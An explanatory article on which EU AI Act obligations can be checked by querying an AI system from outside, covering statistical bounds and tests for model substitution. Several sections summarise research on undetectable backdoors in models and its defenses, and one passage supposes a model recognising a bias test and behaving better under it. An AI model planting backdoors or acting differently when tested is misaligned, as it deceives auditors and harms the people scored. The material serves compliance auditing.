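# Which AI regulatory obligations can be verified by querying a system from outside

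## What the laws require and what an outside tester can see

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Some duties concern what a system does, such as how accurate it is or whether people learn that they are talking to a machine. Others concern how its makers worked, such as which data they trained it on and which risks they considered beforehand. A researcher or journalist checking these duties from outside can usually only send the system inputs and read its outputs. How much this shows about compliance depends on the duty. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and contains duties of nearly every kind.

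### A hiring system seen from outside

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications. Employers use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The employer's software sends a CV and a job description, and the tool returns a score between 0 and 100 with two sentences of explanation. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses of AI. The Commission also warns there that people may be unable to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether an applicant suffered an unfair disadvantage.

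A tester with a paid account writes the inputs and sees the score, the explanation, any accompanying notice and the response time. The tester can send the same CV fifty times to check whether the score varies, or send it twice with only the applicant's name changed. If a score arrives in half a second, the tester also knows that no recruiter approved it first.

An outside tester cannot see the old applications the model learned from, the logs on the company's servers, or any record its staff made of what might go wrong. The tester also cannot see the employer's part of the process. The API returns a score of 62, but whether that means an interview or a rejection depends on a cut-off the employer chose and on a recruiter who may or may not read the CV.

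### Kinds of evidence and levels of access

The API in this example is an *endpoint*, an interface through which a system takes inputs and returns outputs. A chat window is another. An *endpoint test*, also called black-box testing or behavioral probing, consists of sending inputs to an endpoint and evaluating only the outputs. *Artifact inspection* is direct examination of weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), code, datasets, logs or interfaces. *Process documentation* consists of records of what an organisation did or decided, such as risk files, test reports and training records. Artifacts and documentation may both reach an inspector as a folder of files. However, a log is an artifact produced by the system, whereas a manager's policy on how long to keep logs is documentation and does not prove that any logging took place.

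Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a system. With black-box access, they can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signal, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. For the hiring tool, this could show that "recommend" had a probability of 51% for one applicant and 90% for another, even though both received the same recommendation. White-box access lets auditors inspect the weights, source code and training procedure, though typically not the training data. Access to documents and staff is separate, because even full access to the model would not give auditors records such as meeting minutes.

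*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that more intrusive evidence is always better. The same training data can yield many different models, because the result also depends on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings, and these models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. An inspector who had the hiring tool's complete training set therefore could not work out from it how the tool treats a given applicant, but queries to the finished model would at least show this. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It does not expose trade secrets, and the same test can be used on systems that are built quite differently.

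They do not conclude that it is enough. They write that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or establish whether developers followed good practice. In one of their examples, from around 2017, one of the objective functions (the formulas that training optimises) behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxicity. Although users saw the outputs throughout, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it in 2021 from a whistleblower.

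How much an outside tester can verify also depends heavily on how a legislature frames the duty. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as their case study, is about as close as hiring law comes to regulating outputs. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The audit consists largely of calculating selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the ratios between them. A tester with an API account could compute such ratios from invented CVs, but that would not be the audit the law requires. The city's rules call for historical data from real use and allow test data only where the historical data are too few for statistical significance. They forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, and they leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process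 around it. Anyone can check compliance with the duty to publish a summary of the audit by looking for the summary, without querying the tool.

### Who owes the duties

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definitions now in force. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that commissioned its own scoring tool and ran it under its own name would be both.

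The distinction matters to a tester because the two parties may have different endpoints. Querying the software provider's API returns its score. Submitting fictitious applications through the employer's careers page produces an invitation or a rejection, which depends on the score, the employer's cut-off and perhaps a recruiter's opinion. A pattern of unfair rejections from the careers page is evidence of a problem, but it does not show whether the provider or the employer failed in its duty.

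### What the AI Act requires

The fullest requirements fall on high-risk systems. These are systems in a use listed in Annex III of the Act, hiring among them, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I or are such products themselves. Articles 9 to 15 set out what they must satisfy:

- **Article 9, risk management:** a continuous process of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
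- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** a file, complete before the system goes on the market, that demonstrates compliance.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** a technical capacity to record events automatically over the system's lifetime.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, with instructions for use.
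- **Article 14, human oversight:** a design that lets people monitor the system effectively, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** an "appropriate" level of each, held consistently through the lifecycle.

Only Article 15 is mainly about the system's behavior. Articles 13 and 14 concern what deployers and overseers can do with the system, and the other four concern data, records or conduct inside the provider's organisation. On a rough count, an API tester can't directly observe most of what the high-risk chapter covers, although bad outputs may still point to an underlying failure.

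A tester may not be able to tell from the endpoint even whether a system is "high-risk". That label depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company could sell the same text-scoring API to creative writing schools and to recruiters, and a tester would need the sales materials to know which duties apply. A provider may also conclude that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but must document that assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as tools that score applicants usually do.

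Three other groups of duties apply beyond high-risk systems. Article 5 bans certain practices, nine by the European Commission's count, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Article 50 sets transparency duties. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Articles 53 and 55 govern general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

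### When the duties apply

Most of this was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by more than a year. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5), original list | 2 February 2025 |
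| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

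The Commission and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). A tester in December 2026 can therefore look for breaches of Article 5 or Article 50 that an authority could act on at once. If the tester finds that the hiring tool is highly inaccurate, that would not yet breach Article 15, though it might well breach discrimination law.

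Some systems will stay outside the high-risk duties even after 2027. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold by then, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For a private hiring tool, the exemption depends on the date of first sale and the history of its design, and an outside tester can't learn either from the scores the tool returns.

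### Which standards exist

The Act leaves much of the detail behind terms like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as technical specifications that the European standards organisations develop at the Commission's request to translate legal requirements into technical terms. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

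Work on the standards has been slow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Standards on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight were still in development in October. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead points providers of these models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

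The one finished standard, EN 18286, is of little use to somebody with an API account because it covers how a company manages quality. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body, links it to Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) likewise describes requirements for how an organisation defines, implements and maintains such a system. A tester who measured a 4% error rate in the hiring tool would have no harmonised standard on accuracy to compare it with. The tester would have to use the level the provider declared in its instructions for use, if those instructions were available.

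The process for developing the remaining standards is also in dispute. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Who has only the endpoint

Journalists, non-profits and academic researchers often work without the cooperation of the company they examine. Cen and Alur point out that some do not notify the company at all and so have minimal access. Official audits also have limits. California's privacy statute, for example, does not require a business to disclose trade secrets in its risk assessments. Many people who test AI systems can therefore get evidence only by querying the endpoint.

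A public authority is better placed because the AI Act lets it make a reasoned request for a high-risk provider's documentation and logs. It therefore has to decide when an endpoint result is enough and when to ask for more, and the answer may differ between stages of a case. Suspicious scores on a few dozen paired CVs may justify a request for documents even if they fall well short of proof. Closing a complaint on endpoint evidence is riskier than opening one. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider whose hiring tool treats a thousand paired CVs identically could still be in breach of Article 10 if nobody at the company has examined the training data for bias.

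## When a query can refute, bound or confirm compliance

An endpoint test can *refute* compliance by exposing a breach, *bound* the breach rate by putting an upper limit on how often breaches occur, or *confirm* compliance by showing that the provider meets the duty. Which of these results is possible depends on the kind of fact that determines whether the duty is met.

### Four kinds of duty

Duties can depend on a system's outputs, its internal design, how it was made, or an organisation's continuing conduct. The table classifies six provisions of the AI Act on this basis. The wording of Article 50(1) comes from Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which reproduces the official text, and the wording of the other five comes from Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

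| Provision | What it requires | What makes it true | What queries can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | People learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Outputs, including on-screen notices | Refute, bound, sometimes confirm |
| Article 15(3) | The instructions for use declare accuracy levels and metrics | A document, for the declaration; outputs, for its truth | Check the declared figure, if the tester has the instructions |
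| Article 12(1) | The system can record events automatically | Internal design | Almost nothing |
| Article 14(4) | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Internal design, including the overseer's screen | Very little |
| Article 10(2) | Suitable data practices, including an examination for bias | History of its making | Raise or lower suspicion |
| Article 17 | A documented quality management system | Conduct of the organisation | Very little |

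Article 50(1) is worded as a duty about how providers design and develop a system, but compliance depends only on what the user is told. A tester who opens a chat and finds no notice has found a breach, unless the exception for obvious cases applies. That exception depends on what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would notice, so deciding whether it applies requires legal judgment as well as a screenshot.

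Anyone holding the instructions can check whether the provider declared an accuracy level, as Article 15(3) requires. Checking whether the declared level is true means examining the system's outputs, and that question arguably falls under Article 13(2), which requires the instructions to be correct. Article 10 covers both the provider's practices and its datasets. Its second paragraph lists the practices, such as how the provider collected and labelled data and what it assumed the data measured. Its third paragraph sets standards for the datasets themselves, which an inspector could check by opening the files.

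Obligations about history and conduct differ mostly in timing. A provider can't meet a duty to examine training data before release once the release has happened. Article 17, by contrast, requires a provider to keep a quality management system running. The system covers thirteen aspects, from a strategy for regulatory compliance to a description of managers' responsibilities. A provider could stop complying with Article 17 after a period of compliance without changing the model.

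### The identical-outputs argument

For duties outside the output group, a short argument explains why querying falls short:

1. The result of an endpoint test depends only on the inputs the tester sends and on what comes back, including how long it takes.
2. For the duty in question, a compliant provider and a non-compliant provider could offer systems that respond identically to every input. If the systems answer partly at random, they could give each answer with the same probability.
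3. Any endpoint test would therefore return the same verdict on both providers, or the same verdict equally often.
4. One of the two providers complies and the other does not, so a verdict that is right about one is wrong about the other.

Two providers can have identical models even if only one has examined its training data for bias, as Article 10(2) requires. Suppose two companies license the same set of old job applications and train the same model on it, with the same settings and random seed. Analysts at one company examine the data for bias, find nothing that needs changing and document what they did, while the other company does no examination. The two models can still have identical weights, in which case querying them would not reveal which company examined its data.

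An engineer could delete the component that writes logs, and the tool would still return a score of 62 for the same CV. The score would also stay the same if the provider removed the override button from the recruiter's dashboard, which the API does not use, or dismissed its quality managers the day after release.

The construction does not work for Article 50(1), because a chatbot that displays a notice and one that does not cannot respond identically when the notice is part of the response. The argument also stops applying once the tester has evidence beyond the exchange with the endpoint, such as a leaked memo, a copy of the technical file or a good source inside the company.

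### What equal likelihoods do to the odds

Bayes' rule makes the same point in terms of probability. Let C stand for "the provider complies", N for "the provider does not comply" and E for the test results. Then:

P(C | E) / P(N | E) = P(C) / P(N) × P(E | C) / P(E | N)

The left side is the odds of compliance after the test. The first ratio on the right is the odds before the test, and the second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the results were under each hypothesis. If compliant and non-compliant providers were equally likely to produce the results, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, if a regulator puts the odds that a hiring tool can keep logs at four to one, receiving ten thousand ordinary scores from the tool should not change those odds.

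If companies that never examine their data tend to ship more biased tools, then by Bayes' rule a biased tool is evidence that nobody examined the data. It is not proof, because a careless provider could have the same outputs as a careful one. The identical-outputs argument establishes only that possibility, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often it occurs.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of providers examined their training data for bias. Paired CVs would reveal a large gap between ethnic groups in 10% of the tools from those providers, and in 50% of the tools from providers that did not examine their data. If a tester finds a large gap, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The odds of compliance fall from 4 to 0.8, and the probability falls from 80% to about 44%. If the tester finds no large gap, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the probability rises from 80% to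 about 88%. With these figures, finding a large gap changes the estimate much more than finding none.

Once a tester has sent enough paired CVs to know the size of the gap almost exactly, sending more adds almost nothing to the evidence about whether the provider was careful. Even a tester who knew the tool's response to every possible CV would still need to know how often careful and careless providers build tools like it. Querying a single tool can't show that, because it is a fact about providers in general.

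So the objection holds for some duties, up to a point. It helps most with Article 10(2), where bad practice can plausibly lead to bad outputs. It also helps with Article 9, which requires providers to test a system before release against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. If a hiring tool gives a lower score to anyone who writes a date in the American order, it is harder to believe that anyone tested it seriously. The objection helps a little with Article 17, because the quality system is supposed to ensure compliance with the whole Act and a proven breach elsewhere counts against it. It also helps a little with Article 14(4), if the explanations that come with the scores are too garbled for a recruiter to interpret. It barely helps with Article 12(1), because keeping logs has no reason to change a score. Bad scores would suggest missing logs only through a vague expectation that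 firms careless about one thing are careless about others.

How much a shift from 80% to 44% matters depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold determines how often the audit will fail a compliant provider or pass a non-compliant one. A probability of 44% would not overturn a presumption of compliance, but it could support an authority's reasoned request for the provider's documents.

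Clean results pose the opposite danger. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose software that would check AI systems against regulation automatically. They warn that a checker without all the relevant information may pass a non-compliant system, and they consider this error especially serious because nobody then repairs the system. For the AI Act, they would give the checker details of data governance, human oversight and intended use as well as accuracy. An endpoint test does not have all this information, so it would be prone to the same error if it returned "compliant" for the whole high-risk chapter.

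### What a clean run is worth

For duties about outputs, the evidence from a run of tests without a failure can be quantified. If the system fails in a share p of its uses, a test drawn at random from all its uses passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run would be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies:

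(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If a tester opens 3,000 conversations with a customer-service chatbot and sees the required AI notice every time, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the notice is missing from fewer than about 0.1% of conversations. At ten million conversations a year, that limit could still leave 10,000 people uninformed. Lowering it to ten people would require three million test conversations, all with the notice. The 95% confidence level means that a tester who always sets the limit this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty.

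A single missing notice among the 3,000 conversations would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. If the duty allows no exceptions, it would also be enough to refute compliance.

One failure does not refute compliance with a duty stated as a rate. If the hiring tool's instructions declare 96% accuracy, some wrong answers are expected, so the tester needs a sample of cases with known correct answers. If the tool scored 90% on 1,000 such cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the shortfall, because the standard error at that sample size is only about 0.6 percentage points. A sample can also confirm a declared rate to a chosen level of confidence, provided the tester uses the same metric and kind of cases as the provider.

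A rule without exceptions is much harder to confirm because the tester has to check every case, which is possible only when there are few. A tester can confirm that a notice is permanently displayed above the text box of a public web page, at least for that page on that day. A tester can also check every combination of answers on a deterministic form if there are only a few hundred. A free-text endpoint accepts far too many inputs to test them all.

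### Why the bound covers only the inputs sampled

The calculation assumes that each trial is a random draw from the uses the tester wants to know about. Suppose 1% of the people who apply through the hiring tool send CVs in Polish, and the tool misreads every one. A tester who submits 3,000 English CVs and finds no failures gets an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. That limit is correct for English CVs, but the failure rate across all applicants is 1%.

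A random sample of 3,000 would have included about thirty Polish CVs and exposed the fault. If those thirty had all shown no fault, though, the upper limit on the failure rate for Polish applicants alone would have been about 10%, a hundred times higher than the overall limit. A low overall limit can therefore give little assurance about a small group, and discrimination law is often concerned with small groups.

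Outsiders can rarely sample from records of real use, so they write CVs themselves or adapt ones they have collected. The bound then applies to the CVs that testers produce. These CVs may not be independent, and 3,000 variants of one template provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate CVs. Testers also have to start the count again after the model is updated, and the bound holds only if the system behaves the same under test as it does in use.

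Testers can also search for failures deliberately, which is usually the faster way to refute compliance. But if they find none, they can't estimate a failure rate from that result, because they didn't choose the inputs at random.

### Behavior that efficient querying cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in one important case even a clever search would not find what is wrong with a system's outputs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check accuracy on data it has held back, but these spot checks will miss odd behavior on rare inputs, including behavior the company might have created on purpose. The company could then sell customers a secret adjustment, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

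A hidden mechanism of this sort is a *backdoor*. Whoever holds its key can slightly alter any input to get the output they want. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe this, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, then for every training procedure there is a way to plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. Without the key, such a tester cannot find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree.

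The identical-outputs argument extends to this case even though the two classifiers' outputs differ. A query could reveal the difference, but nobody without the key will find the right one. This matters most for Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their outputs. Queries can refute that kind of resilience by finding an attack that works, but they can't confirm it. The 3/n bound still holds, because inputs that trigger the backdoor are extremely rare in ordinary use, but it limits only ordinary failures, not those caused by someone with the key.

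A backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain training methods, including one for small networks built on random features. These proofs need stronger assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems, which much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers also relies on.

The theorem concerns what a dishonest trainer could do. It is not evidence that any provider has done it, or a reason for a regulator to suspect one hiring tool more than another.

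*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way around this result and shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new random values of u and takes the most common answer, which is very unlikely to be wrong. An attacker gains little by corrupting the answer to x + y, because the user almost never asks for it directly.

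The method needs only query access, so an employer could in principle wrap it around a purchased tool. But it works only if the correct answers follow certain kinds of pattern, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and it is doubtful that an applicant's suitability for a job does. The method also produces a cleaned-up answer without showing whether the tool had a backdoor. That may be enough for the employer, but it doesn't help an authority decide whether the provider broke the law.

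*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoor attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a model is exactly as hard as learning the underlying function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defending is easier than learning, but still impossible for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

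The most recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), further narrows the threat from attackers who can only mislabel training examples. The model has to learn the hidden trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun the same training and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, an easily learned rule worked for the attacker and the defender could recover it, but neither succeeded with a rule built to be unlearnable. The result does not cover the 2022 backdoors because they are not inserted through labels. The defender also needs the model's weights and a collection of known triggers, which someone with only an API account does not have.

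### How a published mapping sorts the checks

The four kinds of duty can be compared with a practical scheme in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025). The paper breaks the high-risk requirements into 48 parts and attaches 66 verification activities to them, each labelled a control or a test. Controls are process-based safeguards such as governance structures and documentation. Tests are empirical evaluations of how a system behaves or performs.

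| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
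| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **53** | **13** |

Controls outnumber tests by about four to one, roughly as one would expect from reading the Act, but the count of tests is generous. At least six of the thirteen tests look more like controls under the definitions that Buscemi and colleagues give, because an assessor could complete them by reading reports and never run the system. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether someone has exposed the system to extreme loads. For red teaming, the assessor checks whether adversarial testing takes place, and for fairness, whether the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups. Benchmark suites such as COMPL-AI, which score a model's outputs directly, fit the definition of a test better.

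The same pattern appears in the paper's worked example, a system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The entry for red teaming records that the system was tested with synthetic attacks, but not how many it detected.

Someone with access only to an endpoint can run few of the thirteen tests. They could check whether any confidence scores the endpoint returns match actual accuracy, and whether any explanations or highlighted inputs it returns make sense. The encryption test covers data in transit and in storage, but an outsider can see only whether the connection is encrypted.

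All seven activities for human oversight, including manual override, informed consent and audit trails, are classed as controls. This is consistent with placing Article 14(4) among the design duties, but some controls can still be tested by using the system. The manual override activity, for example, is to check whether an operator can take control at any time, and the obvious way to find out is to try it from the operator's screen.

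At least eight of the 53 controls concern things an ordinary user could look for in the product's interface, including disclaimers, plain language, accessibility, opt-outs and the notice that people are dealing with an AI system. An official could check for that notice by opening a chat window, without asking the provider for documents.

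## Whether the system tested is the system in use

Every calculation so far applies only if the responses come from the system the law regulates and that system behaves the same for the tester as for ordinary users. Otherwise, 3,000 conversations without a violation are not evidence of how the regulated system behaves for ordinary users.

With the hiring tool, this could go wrong in three ways. The software company, or a reseller, might run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Either might recognise the tester's account and treat it better than other customers' accounts. Even if the company is honest, the underlying model might detect that paired CVs look like a bias test and score them more evenly than it scores real applicants.

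### A different model behind the endpoint

A company that runs a large language model for customers can save money on computing by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower precision) or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Customers see only the text, which usually looks normal. This matters to a regulator because accuracy or bias measured on one model may not hold for another.

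To detect a switch, a tester can collect responses from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, and then ask whether both sets could have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built one from a simple measure of similarity, the number of positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If x and x′ are responses from the trusted copy, y and y′ are responses from the endpoint, and k counts the matches, the test statistic estimates:

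D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here E means the average over many pairs. Suppose two responses from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the endpoint. If the models are the same, a response from one source should also match a response from the other at about 12 positions, and D is about 0. If the cross-matches average only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether chance could explain a D of 6, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recompute D after each shuffle. The endpoint fails if the real value is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

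In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, with about ten responses per prompt. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It detected every swap between different models except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

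They then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave responses that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the responses from its version of one small Llama model were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. These results don't prove dishonesty, since a badly implemented sampling setting would also change the responses.

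Providers who want to avoid detection can make the test much less effective. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried existing methods against such providers. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its quantized version's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. When a quantized version supplied only 20% of the responses, the power of the equality test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so the result carried no information. On smaller models, the power was usually near 5% even when the quantized version supplied every response, far below the power Gao and colleagues had found.

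Some endpoints also return the probability the model assigned to each token, and Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. But a provider can stop returning them, and different hardware changes the probabilities slightly even when the model is the same.

### Honest variation and newer tests

Work in 2026 has concentrated on false alarms. Honest providers serve the same model at different temperatures (which control how random the responses are), with different hidden instructions and on different hardware. A test that compares an endpoint with a single reference setup can mistake any of these differences for a change of model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 equality test on five models while varying their instructions, temperature and access to retrieved documents. The test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30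 trials where the model was the right one.

Another test uses moderately obscure facts. A model answers common questions much as its competitors do, and answers very obscure ones inconsistently. On some questions in between, it repeatedly gives the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models give different answers. The auditor uses the developer's official endpoint to collect a few hundred such questions, and asks them there again to measure how often that endpoint disagrees with itself. The auditor then puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint, which fails if it disagrees with the official answers more often than chance would explain.

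The method had no false alarms in the same 30 trials and caught all 60 substitutions tested alongside them. On six platforms that resell access to well-known models, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which were advertised as Anthropic's Claude models. For one of these, the official endpoint's answers differed between repeated runs on 4.3% of questions, while the reseller's answers differed from the official ones on 47.9%. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as grounds for further investigation, because a difference in answers doesn't show what caused it.

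*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses partial substitution, where the provider sends only a fraction of requests to another model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. An honest provider may use a different temperature or different instructions, which shifts the whole batch, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the batch and then counts the responses that are still highly surprising. Two older tests, when calibrated to allow for the same variation, had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests. The new test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits.

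The test did fail almost completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings and long responses. Its power never rose above 7%, even when a quarter of requests were rerouted. This is a problem for a regulator because a provider would create a similar case if it fixed a fault in its newest version but left some customers on the old one.

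How many queries a tester needs depends on how often rerouted answers look wrong. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of requests rerouted, q is the chance that a rerouted answer looks wrong, and δ is the accepted risk of missing the switch. This is the rule of three again, with εq as the failure rate. For a small model quantized to 4 bits, q was 0.42 with one kind of prompt that allowed varied answers. At that q, a tester needs about 72 queries to detect rerouting of 10% of requests with a 5% risk of a miss. With a prompt that allowed little variation, q was 0.06, barely above the rate of false positives, and the test could not tell the two rates apart.

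All these methods need a reference, and there may not be one for the hiring tool, because its weights are private and the company's API is the only official endpoint. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier sample from the same endpoint can also serve as the reference. This would reveal a later change, but not a model that was wrong from the start. A sample from an employer's account would be better because it would show whether the tester and the employer are getting the same tool.

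Showing that the tested model matches the one in use is also not enough, because the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to AI systems, which include the instructions, filters and score cut-offs built around a model. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits because its provider openly adds its own instructions to every request. Those flags are false alarms if the audit is meant to check only which weights are running. But hidden instructions to favor recent graduates would matter more to a hiring tool's compliance than whether its weights are stored in 8 or 16 bits.

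Cryptographic proofs could establish which model ran, if the provider cooperates. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to a small sample of requests.

### Providers that recognise the tester

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The emission controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had tested genuine Volkswagens and measured their emissions correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and took more than a year to admit what the software did.

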